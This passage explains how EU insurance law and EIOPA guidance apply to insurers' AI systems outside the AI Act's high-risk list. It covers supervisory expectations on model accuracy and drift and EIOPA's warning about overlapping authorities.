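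For motor pricing and other uses outside the high-risk list, insurers must still follow general insurance law, including the governance and risk management rules in the Solvency II Directive. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion in August 2025 on how these rules apply to AI. The opinion is guidance for national supervisors and creates no new duties. Under it, supervisors should expect insurers to keep their systems accurate and robust throughout their life, with controls in proportion to the risk. A French supervisor can therefore question a motor insurer about drift, much as an American supervisor can, even though the insurer has no specific duty like the one in Article 72.

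EIOPA also warned in a letter of April 2026 that the AI Act and insurance law may overlap or be inconsistent, according to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026). EIOPA added that supervision could become inconsistent if a member state gives responsibility for the AI Act to an authority other than its insurance supervisor. A health insurer might then have to report a drifting model to one authority and explain the resulting losses to another.
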